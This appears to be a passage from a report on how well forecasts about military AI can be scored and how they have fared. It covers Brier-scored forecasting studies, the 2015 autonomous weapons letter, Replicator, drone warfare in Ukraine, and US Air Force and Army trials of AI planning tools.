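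The panel counts a problem as solved only when the institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. A "yes" for 2027 is very unlikely because the solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, which earns a Brier score of 0.0004 if the answer is "no". The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven problems. With a similar delay, a proof published in 2026 would not count until 2033.

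Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has different rules. The AI must work independently, and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 forecasters' median was December 2035. If a mathematician had partly guided the AI, someone judging the question strictly might not count the proof, even after a journal had published it.

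Forecasts that assumed AI would be slow to master difficult reasoning, including those of the tournament's superforecasters, look clearly too cautious since the Olympiad result of July 2025. The result also weakens any estimate of military AI that depends on models staying weak at mathematics or programming. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly armies will adopt AI, because solving an Olympiad problem doesn't depend on military procurement.

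### Twenty-five-year forecasts about states

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts about states over periods closer to those of defence planning. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

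| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Experts' forecasts of proliferation had less than half the baseline's error, while non-experts' forecasts had a quarter less error than the baseline. On borders, both groups had about a quarter less error than the baseline, so expertise didn't help. Errors on borders also grew 2.5 times faster than errors on proliferation as the forecast horizon lengthened. The baseline was hard to beat because it used the true frequency of change, which nobody knew in advance.

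The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Still, the contrast between proliferation and borders makes sense. A bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists can watch, whereas a single war or negotiation can move a border. Proliferation is a question of adoption, meaning which states will acquire a weapon. Specialists may therefore also be able to forecast which states will field large autonomous warships, since these require shipyards and money. They have less to observe when a state can copy software onto drones it already owns.

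Forecasters also need to account for how risk accumulates over long horizons. If an event has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, its chance over T years is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. People who feel that a risk is "about 1%" often give nearly the same number for 25 years as for a century.

### Scored forecasts about military AI are rare

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, came closest to testing forecasts about military AI. In 2020 it opened Foretell, a site with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. CSET researchers split broad scenarios, such as an AI industry that relies on defence money, into measurable trends (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020, *Future Indices*). The forecasters then predicted each trend, and the researchers compared the crowd's forecast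 with a projection from past data.

For example, the projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with a 95% confidence interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and actual trade was $560 billion. Dividing each error by the width of the interval gives 0.3 for the crowd and 0.5 for the projection. Across 16 resolved questions, CSET found average errors of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projection. The crowd was more accurate than the projection on nine questions, less accurate on two, and tied with it on five.

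Only two of the 16 questions concerned military AI, and both were about Pentagon spending. The crowd beat the projection on AI contracts and tied with it on AI grants. Some questions stayed open after the period they covered had begun, which may have helped the crowd. These results are promising for forecasting budgets, but they can't show whether anyone can forecast how AI weapons will perform or what they will do in a war.

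In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger government-backed programme (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). Forecasters in other projects have taken on more ambitious questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) presents forecasts by Metaculus professionals on AI in nuclear command. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, 30 experts forecast the course of twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, so their forecasts can't be fully scored for another 14 years. Far too few forecasts on military AI have resolved to say who is good at making them.

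Most expert claims on the subject lack a date or a threshold, so even those that may be right can't be marked true or false. For example, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on AI and military power, described to a group of forecasters how commanders 15 to 30 years from now might review an AI's plans, find them better than their staff's and gradually come to trust them. He thinks the main limit for armed forces is finding the best way to use AI, not getting access to it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz similarly warned that a technical breakthrough is not the same as government adoption. In the same interview Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, suggested that the transformative uses would be in decision support, which he admitted is difficult to define.

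### Writing a question that can be scored

Scharre's claim about trust could become this question: "If the US Army has issued AI planning software to at least five divisions by 31 December 2028, will at least three of them carry out an attack that the software planned, in a major exercise, by 31 December 2030?"

The question has two dates and two thresholds. It also needs to define when software has planned an attack. For instance, the software could count as the planner if commanders kept its choice of objective, route and start time. The resolution source could be a GAO report published by mid-2031. Since GAO might not write one, the question should name a substitute in advance, such as three retired officers with access to the exercise records. The persuasion question about OpenAI had no such substitute.

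The "if" separates whether the software is issued from whether officers use it. Without it, a forecaster who expected officers to embrace the software but Congress to delay it would give the same low probability as one who expected officers to ignore it. A second question should cover the case where fewer than five divisions have the software. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 70% chance if the software is widely issued and a 15% chance if it isn't, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will be. Their overall forecast is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 37%.

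If the Army issues the software, the 15% forecast is void and only the 70% forecast counts. Its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if three divisions use the plans and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Suppose a simple baseline forecast is 25%, because one in four earlier software tools were adopted this quickly. Its score is 0.56 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

If 70% is the right probability, the forecaster's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, against 0.41 for the baseline. Exaggerating to 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But the baseline would still score better three times in ten, so it takes many questions to tell skill from luck.

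Conditional forecasts don't establish causation. A gap between 70% and 15% doesn't mean that issuing the software causes officers to trust it, because the Army might issue it widely only after officers start to like it.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) offer a way to choose which questions are worth this trouble. They asked 24 people which events would most change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. They then had forecasters rate each question by how far its answer could be expected to shift their views. An event with a 1% chance that would move a forecaster by 30 percentage points adds only 0.3 points to the expected shift, while one with a 50% chance that would move them by 5 points adds 2.5. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular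 ones on forecasting sites, though only eight forecasters did the rating.

It may soon be easy to find enough forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters in a preliminary table covering questions drawn from datasets. Such systems could cheaply answer thousands of questions about military AI. Scoring their answers would still depend on armed forces releasing the results of their trials and exercises, which they often have good reasons to keep secret.

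## Autonomous weapons: forecasts against the combat record

Few forecasts about military AI can be checked yet, but politicians, scientists and officials have published several about uncrewed weapons that can be compared with the large combat record from the war in Ukraine. A fair comparison has to distinguish autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from piloted drones, which a person steers and aims remotely. Most drones in Ukraine are piloted, so their success doesn't confirm forecasts about autonomous weapons.

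### The goals Congress set in 2000

In 2000 the US Congress set goals for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015 (law quoted in Laird, *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*). Missing such a target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a failed prediction, because a legislature may set a target high on purpose. The goals also covered any vehicle without a crew on board, including remotely piloted drones.

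*UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, ranked deep strike, which means attacking targets far behind enemy lines, among the most important parts of an air campaign. The Pentagon's main candidate for the job was a stealthy unmanned aircraft called J-UCAS, but the Pentagon ended that programme in 2006. In August 2010, the Air Force had 150 Predators and 46 Reapers, armed drones that pilots flew from the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Boom* (2010).

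Whether these drones met the goal depends on which aircraft are counted. The Air Force also had about 160 bombers. If every armed drone counts, and bombers are the only crewed aircraft included, 196 of 356 aircraft were unmanned, or 55%. But Predators were slow and easy to shoot down, and they mostly attacked insurgents who had no air defences. A stricter count, limited to aircraft that could reach a well-defended target, includes no unmanned aircraft that the Pentagon had acknowledged. This is closer to what Congress wanted. The Air Force later expected about 45% of its future long-range strike force to be unmanned, according to a 2006 briefing to the NDIA, an American defence industry association. The related goals ran to 2025, when every bomber in service still had a crew.

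The Army missed the ground goal by a wide margin. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Limited funding partly explains the failure. Laird puts planned spending on unmanned systems in 2010 at about $4 billion, 93% of it for aircraft, which left only about $280 million for land and sea. The most prominent formal programme was Future Combat Systems, whose vehicles Gates cancelled in 2009.

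American forces in Iraq did have thousands of small ground robots by then, mostly for inspecting and destroying bombs. In the air and on land, the forces got plenty of unmanned machines, but for easier jobs than the ones Congress had named. Something similar has happened in Ukraine. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that monthly ground-robot missions rose from 7,511 in January to more than 30,000 in October, doubling about every four and a half months. The count includes carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, so it doesn't show how often the robots fight.

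### The 2015 open letter

In July 2015, AI researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), which campaigns for such a ban, lists 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the letter, now lists 34,378 signatories on its page *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories defined these weapons clearly, including armed quadcopters that search for people meeting set criteria and excluding drones whose targets humans choose.

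| Forecast in the letter | Question | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is feasible "within years, not decades" | Performance | Right for narrow tasks, doubtful for finding people or hidden vehicles |
| If one major power pushes ahead, an arms race is virtually inevitable | Adoption | Heavy investment by several powers, but no agreed test of an arms race |
| They will be cheap and ubiquitous, the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" | Fielding and adoption | Not yet, although piloted drones are |
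| Terrorists and warlords will get them in time | Adoption | No deadline, so the forecast can't fail |

The signatories reasoned that autonomous weapons would spread because they needed no rare or expensive materials. This was a good argument, and it turned out to describe piloted drones very well. The signatories underestimated how much armies could do with cheap aircraft and human pilots before they needed software to choose targets. Footage of piloted drones in Ukraine does not confirm the letter's forecast, because the letter's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them.

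The letter was also a warning, meant to prevent what it described. But governments did not agree on a general ban in the following decade, so a successful campaign can't explain why the weapons are still uncommon.

### Replicator's two-year deadline

In August 2023 Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator, a programme to buy unmanned systems cheap enough to lose. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). The deadline and rough number make this goal much easier to score than the open letter.

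*DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a former official who said American forces had received hundreds of drones by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme until earlier that summer, also spoke of hundreds delivered, with thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*, 2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports Allen's more favourable verdict. The programme missed its stated goal, which was to field thousands of drones, though putting that many on contract is an achievement. The Pentagon would not release figures, so nobody outside it knows how large the shortfall was.

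In October 2023 Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House committee that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. He was right, but anyone who simply assumed that weapons programmes arrive late would have made the same prediction.

Some of the programme's weapons were also less autonomous than its label suggested. One of its first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a flying bomb whose operator watches its video and chooses the target. Delivering thousands of them on time would still have provided little evidence about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that swarming, in which machines coordinate an attack among themselves, would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’* notes that the effort has continued under a new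 office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which concentrates on larger attack drones.

*The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine made and used 4 million drones in 2025, or about 11,000 a day. Replicator delivered far fewer than that in two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Replicator, because most of Ukraine's drones were simple short-range models that would be of little use across the Pacific. But the technology was available to both countries, so a forecast based on the technology alone would have missed a difference of several orders of magnitude. Forecasts of how many weapons will be fielded also have to consider who is buying them and how urgently.

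### Which functions software controls

Claims that drones are "AI-powered" can refer to very different functions. The table separates the three that matter most for calling a weapon autonomous.

| Function | What software did in fielded weapons by 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Flew long-range drones to coordinates set before launch | Strong, because both sides do it every week and investigators can examine wreckage |
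| Final approach | Steered a drone onto a target that its pilot had marked | Good evidence that it exists, poor evidence of how many drones have it |
| Target choice | Selected radars for some munitions, and apparently vehicles for a few newer drones | Weak for vehicles, because makers rarely explain what the operator still does |

The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses, shows the problem with the last row. It costs about $5,000, flies up to 200 km and can engage targets "semi-autonomously", according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). It is a software-assisted piloted drone if an operator approves each truck it attacks, but an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to a road and leaves it to find a truck. Ukraine has released footage of Hornets hunting lorries up to 160 km behind the front, but a strike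 looks the same on video whether a person or a program chose the target. To tell which it was, an outside investigator would need the software or the mission logs, which armies keep secret.

Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and often performed worse than people expected. Human pilots and engineers still supplied most of the intelligence. His judgement is more credible because he believes drones have revolutionised war, and claiming that autonomy worked would have helped his case. Two years earlier, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had also found that humans piloted most drones in Ukraine and that few drones were networked together. Between the two reports, the number and range of piloted drones grew enormously, while automated target selection advanced much less.

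Radar-hunting munitions are an older exception. Israel's Harop can home in on a transmitting radar by itself, and Azerbaijan had about 50 of them in 2020. A radar's transmissions reveal its position, so software can recognise it far more easily than a tank under trees. A case from Libya is disputed. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, were among the weapons used to pursue retreating fighters there in 2020. They did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

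### The case against a drone revolution

As Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They tested and rejected the claims that drones favour the attacker, that they let weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. Their evidence came from the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and they concentrated on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms.

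Their explanation extends Biddle's theory about exposure on the ground to the air. Since the 1960s, air defences have become so deadly that an aircraft has to avoid detection to survive, while the defender has to find it without revealing its own radars. Large drones face the same problem, and they are also slow and rely on radio links that an enemy can jam. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used decoys to expose Armenian air defences, and it had Turkish advisers, jammers and artillery as well as drones. Armenian troops often moved in the open in daylight. In the battle for the city of Shusha, fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from attacking armoured vehicles. About 400 special forces troops, who had marched for five days through forests and ravines, fought for the streets at close range.

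The finding about attackers has held up well in Ukraine, where even Zagorodnyuk thinks drones currently favour the defence. The reason differs from the one Calcara and colleagues gave. They expected air defences to stop drones, but in Ukraine small drones stop attackers by spotting and hitting almost anyone who moves. Close combat also continues. Russia sends forward groups of a few soldiers, some of whom reach Ukrainian positions and fight there.

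Their finding that drones alone could not overcome a weak state's conventional military inferiority is more doubtful. They used the example of Ukraine, which has about a third of Russia's population yet had almost stopped the Russian advance by 2026. Michael Carpenter, a former American ambassador, told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's uncrewed technology and new ways of fighting had cancelled out Russia's advantages in population and territory. But Ukraine also had artillery, Western money and air defences, and a satellite network that Russia lacked. Its success therefore doesn't refute a claim about drones alone, but that qualification also makes the finding less useful to a government deciding how many drones to buy.

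Calcara and colleagues' argument was weaker when they generalised. They argued that they had studied the wars with the most drones, so there was little reason to expect a transformation elsewhere. This holds only if later wars resemble earlier ones in scale. They list 240 Israeli loitering munitions for Azerbaijan, and Ukraine makes more than that in an hour. They did warn that their conclusions covered only the current generation of drones. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) explicitly argues that medium-altitude drones are vulnerable, and that narrower claim has held up much better than the article's title.

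### Production, hits and casualties in Ukraine

When Replicator began in 2023, observers thought Ukraine might be using 10,000 drones a month. A forecaster who expected this to double every year would have predicted 40,000 a month in 2025. Ukrainian production that year averaged about 333,000 a month. The difference between drones used and drones made can't explain an eightfold error. Fielding had been the slow part of Future Combat Systems and Replicator, but in Ukraine it grew faster than even annual doubling would have predicted.

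In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera, failed to reach their target. If each drone costs $350 and 30% succeed, each hit costs about $1,170. That is still cheap, although a hit doesn't always destroy a vehicle.

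Small drones cause around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to The Kyiv Independent. Zagorodnyuk gives a similar figure for the share of Russian casualties caused by Ukrainian drone units. Neither explains how the figure was calculated. Much of the evidence comes from ePoints, a Ukrainian scheme in which units submit video of their kills and receive points to buy more drones. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (Gentile and Radin, 2026) describes the scheme. Requiring video makes kills harder to invent, but it may overstate the share caused by drones, because drones film their own attacks and mines don't. If units recorded 90% of the casualties from drones but only 40% of those from everything else, drones would appear to cause 80% of casualties when they really caused 64%.

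Figures from a single day allow a rough check of the 80% share. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted a record 2,980 Russian losses on 8 November 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Forces Set New Record* reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, the specialist drone branch, killed or wounded 801 Russians that day. That is only 27% of the total, but ordinary brigades have their own drone units, which would have to account for nearly 1,600 more to bring the share to 80%. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the two published numbers.

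Weather also affects how well drones work. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the branch's daily count fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog on 13 November. Part of that 36% drop may reflect hits that nobody could film. Fog had also hampered Azerbaijan's drones at Shusha six years earlier, and a forecaster could have learned from that case that an attacker would wait for bad weather.

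Even the amount of ground that changed hands in November 2026 is disputed. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put Russia's net gain at just under 20 km² (Smart and Pfarrer, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, 2026). The Ukrainian journalist Костенко reports that Ukraine won back 88 km² and that Russia lost ground overall (*ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, 2026). A retired officer of the Russian-backed Luhansk militia claimed that Russia took about 300 km² (Lenta.ru, *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре*, 2026).

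The spread reflects differences in counting as well as propaganda. The institute found that Russian forces had seized or consolidated nearly 197 km² before it subtracted their losses elsewhere. The same answer to "Will Russia gain territory in November?" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which map the question named. For the whole of 2026, Ukraine's army chief puts Russia's gain at about 1,700 km², while Russia claims 6,500 km² (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). These are about 0.3% and 1.1% of Ukraine, so both figures describe a very slow advance.

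### From radio control to nets

The drones of 2026 developed as each army quickly countered the other's measures. Neither army announces when a device enters service, so the dates here are approximate.

| Device | In wide use from | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drones | Early 2023, Ukraine first | Under a year, until Russia had copied them in large numbers |
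| Jammers in trenches and on vehicles | Late 2023 | Under a year before drones on cables began to bypass them |
| Fibre-optic drones | Mid-2024, Russia first | Six to nine months, until Ukraine had its own |
| Automated final guidance | 2024–25, Ukraine first | Still spreading in 2026 |
| Interceptor drones | 2024 against scout drones, 2025 against long-range ones | Still growing in May 2026 |
| Nets over roads | Early 2025, Russia first | A few months, until Ukraine hung its own, and pilots on both sides look for gaps |

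Jamming works so well because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power on the target, it receives the jammer's signal 10,000 times more strongly than the pilot's. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when control matters most.

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by unrolling a thin cable that carries its video and commands. China supplies most of the cable to both sides, and the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to $2,500. If the drone itself costs $350, the total rose from $650 to $2,850. At the old price, a cable drone gave more hits per dollar than a $350 radio drone whenever jamming cut the radio drone's hit rate to less than 54% of the cable drone's. At the new price, that threshold is 12%. The price rise hurt Russia more than Ukraine because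 Russia had invested more heavily in cables.

Automated final guidance solves the same problem without a cable. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a $100 module reliably raised a $350 drone's hit rate from 15% to 75%, the cost per hit would fall from about $2,300 to $600, and every combat unit would want the module. Yet Zagorodnyuk found that human control was still dominant a year later. Limited supply may explain some of this, but the usual gain in combat was probably smaller than the best reported gains.

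Interceptor drones have been more clearly successful. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and the Ukrainian Air Force says it shot down or suppressed 94% of them. An adviser to the defence minister credited interceptor drones with downing about 30% of Russia's attack drones. A Sting interceptor costs about $2,300 and a Russian Shahed-type drone at least $35,000, so Ukraine could use up to 15 interceptors per kill and still spend less than Russia.

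Even so, 94 drones got through. American bomber forces could not sustain losses of 20% a raid in 1943, but one-way drones are not meant to return. Russia can therefore continue at a loss rate of 94% as long as its factories can replace the drones and it considers the damage done by the rest worthwhile. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports that more than 630 drones appeared over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier.

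In February 2026 Russia also lost access to Starlink, the American satellite network its pilots had used to steer drones at long range. Rob Lee, who had studied the tank losses of 2022, told The Kyiv Independent that this was truly game-changing. An engineer could have predicted in 2022 that each side would try to cut the other's links, since armies have jammed radios for more than a century. It would have been much harder to predict that a decision about access to one company's satellites would disrupt those links more than many jammers did.

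### Casualties and victory

A weapon's share of casualties doesn't measure how many casualties there are or which side can sustain them. An army that recruits 35,000 soldiers a month grows if it loses 30,000 and shrinks if it loses 40,000, but drones could cause 80% of the losses in either case. Artillery caused more than half of the casualties in the First World War, and both the winners and the losers had plenty of it. CNAS argued in 2024 that drones had not given either side in the Ukraine war a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's commercial technology.

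Gentile and Radin think that the totals now favour Ukraine and that it is winning by attrition. Ukraine's defence ministry had aimed to kill 200 Russians for every square kilometre Russia took and to eliminate at least 50,000 a month. In April 2026 the ministry counted 35,203 killed or seriously wounded while Russia took 141 km², or about 250 for each square kilometre. The General Staff counted 68,104 in November. The Kyiv Independent reported in May that Russia was already losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them.

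*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Torres, writing as Jomini of the West, 2026) is more cautious. Torres puts the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength at 80 to 95%. But Russia still captured some ground in the last week of November, and Ukraine gained none. Torres also publishes the conditions that would make him lower his estimate and reports which of his past judgements were wrong, so readers can check his record.

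These readings differ less about what is happening at the front than about what will follow. Gentile and Radin's forecast depends on Russian losses becoming politically unbearable, and their own comparison shows how uncertain that is. About 350 Americans died in one week of the Tet Offensive in 1968, while Russia now loses over 300 soldiers a day and its government faces little effective opposition. Drone statistics can't be used to predict when stronger opposition might emerge.

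Russia's losses depend on its own decisions as well as on Ukraine's drones. Officers of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told Rushton that Russian commanders had deadlines for taking ground during peace talks and could not call off failing attacks. If Moscow dropped the deadlines, its casualties might fall sharply even if Ukraine's drones stayed the same. Both governments also restrict news of their own losses, and most of the detailed figures are Ukrainian counts of Russian losses. Outsiders can see that Russia's advance has become slow and brings heavy casualties, but they cannot tell how close either army is to collapse.

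### Other seas, skies and armed groups

Millions of drone flights in Ukraine provide a large sample for estimating hit rates there, but only one case for estimating how drones affect the outcome of a war. Other wars may be fought under different conditions. In Ukraine, the front has barely moved for long periods, neither air force can fly freely over it, and both sides buy drone parts from China. An air force that controlled the sky could attack drone factories and crews in ways that neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed.

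At sea, small, remotely piloted Ukrainian boats have had effects out of proportion to their cost, helping drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea in 2022–24. Hill (2026), in the personal newsletter *Ukraine Update*, reports that drones stopped shipping in the Sea of Azov in July 2026 and that Ukraine brought down a span of the Kerch bridge in November. By Hill's account, Ukraine spent weeks destroying radars and air defences before attacking the bridge with drones and several types of missile together. If that is right, it fits what Calcara and colleagues found about combining drones with other weapons. But these are narrow waters close to Ukrainian bases. The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have enough range for a war in the Pacific and can withstand the weather there.

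The evidence from Ukraine about defence against long-range drones has held up better elsewhere. In the 2026 war with Iran, Shahed drones did more than a billion dollars of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, according to The Kyiv Independent, and over 200 Ukrainian drone specialists had gone there to help by March. Zagorodnyuk concludes that an air force can now dominate at high altitude and still fail to stop cheap drones below. The Gulf states and the United States had far stronger air forces than Ukraine, so the problem doesn't come only from Ukraine's weakness. But it comes from the drones' numbers and cost rather than from autonomous targeting, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't have to choose a target.

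Armed groups have used piloted drones for years. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Hamas used drones against Israeli observation posts in October 2023. These attacks partly support the 2015 letter's reasoning about cheap technology, but not its forecast about autonomous weapons. Such groups lack the factories and engineers that let Ukraine redesign its drones every few weeks, so jamming may work against their drones for longer. A small guidance module that follows a target the pilot has marked would help against jamming, and these groups will probably get one well before they get software that can choose targets.

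## AI in command: trials, experiments and wartime use

Software that picks its own targets is still rare, but several armed forces already use software that proposes targets and plans for people to approve. American officers expect it to give them "decision advantage". That phrase covers four claims: staffs will process information faster, they will need fewer people, commanders will make better decisions, and the faster side will win. Processing speed is a question of the software's performance. The size of staffs and the quality of decisions depend on how officers use the software, and whether the faster side wins is a question about its effects.

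### Eight seconds against 16 minutes

The US Air Force has run the best-documented trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in Las Vegas since April 2025. Each lasts about two weeks and covers one small part of planning an air battle. Programmers, mostly from private companies, write tools for that part, and the organisers compare the results with those of crews working without the tools.

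In the second trial, in summer 2025, crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force recalls that an algorithm produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

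If an officer needs 30 seconds to check a solution, checking 6,000 of them would take 50 hours. The staff would have to let software discard nearly all of them, so the actual gain in speed depends on how much checking officers are willing to give up.

The gain is also smaller when the rest of the work stays slow. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. If every step took equally long, making this one 120 times faster would shorten the whole process by less than 8%. A follow-up experiment in May 2026 therefore linked three functions: identifying what is out there, matching forces to it and generating plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This is one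 officer's account, and the Air Force was still analysing its data, but it is probably a better guide to what a headquarters would gain than the 120-fold figure.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The evidence for smaller staffs comes mostly from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. Since 2020 it has held exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now combines data from satellites and other sensors on one map, highlights possible targets, and passes the ones officers choose through the chain of approval to a unit that can fire.

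*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study, reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The study does not explain how the match in performance was measured, and it mentions no opponent in the exercises who tried to hide or to plant false targets, whereas the 2003 cell had to find a real enemy.

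The count of 20 also leaves out the people who built and maintained the software. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, took part. Their engineers worked beside the soldiers and revised the system in 90-day cycles. If 21 companies each kept ten people on the project, those people would outnumber the targeting cell about ten to one. But the same programmers can serve many headquarters, so the reduction in staff could be large once several corps use the system. By contrast, in 1971 GAO found no sign that electronic sensors like Igloo White's would reduce the number of people needed.

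The often-repeated figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is only a goal. To meet it, 20 people would each have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, for as long as the battle lasts. C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now pass a target in under a minute, so some parts of the process are already that fast.

Soldiers also noticed that the algorithms became less accurate when the weather changed, and sometimes switched them off. The developers then improved them. An enemy who learned which conditions made the algorithms least accurate could choose to move in those conditions, as Russian infantry did when it attacked under fog.

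### 97% against 48%

The third DASH trial, in September 2025, produced evidence that machines might also plan better than people. Seven teams of programmers worked with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The people took about 19 minutes to plan, and the software took less than one.

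Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. People and software received the same roughly 20-page briefing, but the company with the best tool first reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations.

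The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical human performance. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85% and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, luck alone would lift the best score to about 93%. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the winning tool would probably score lower in a second test.

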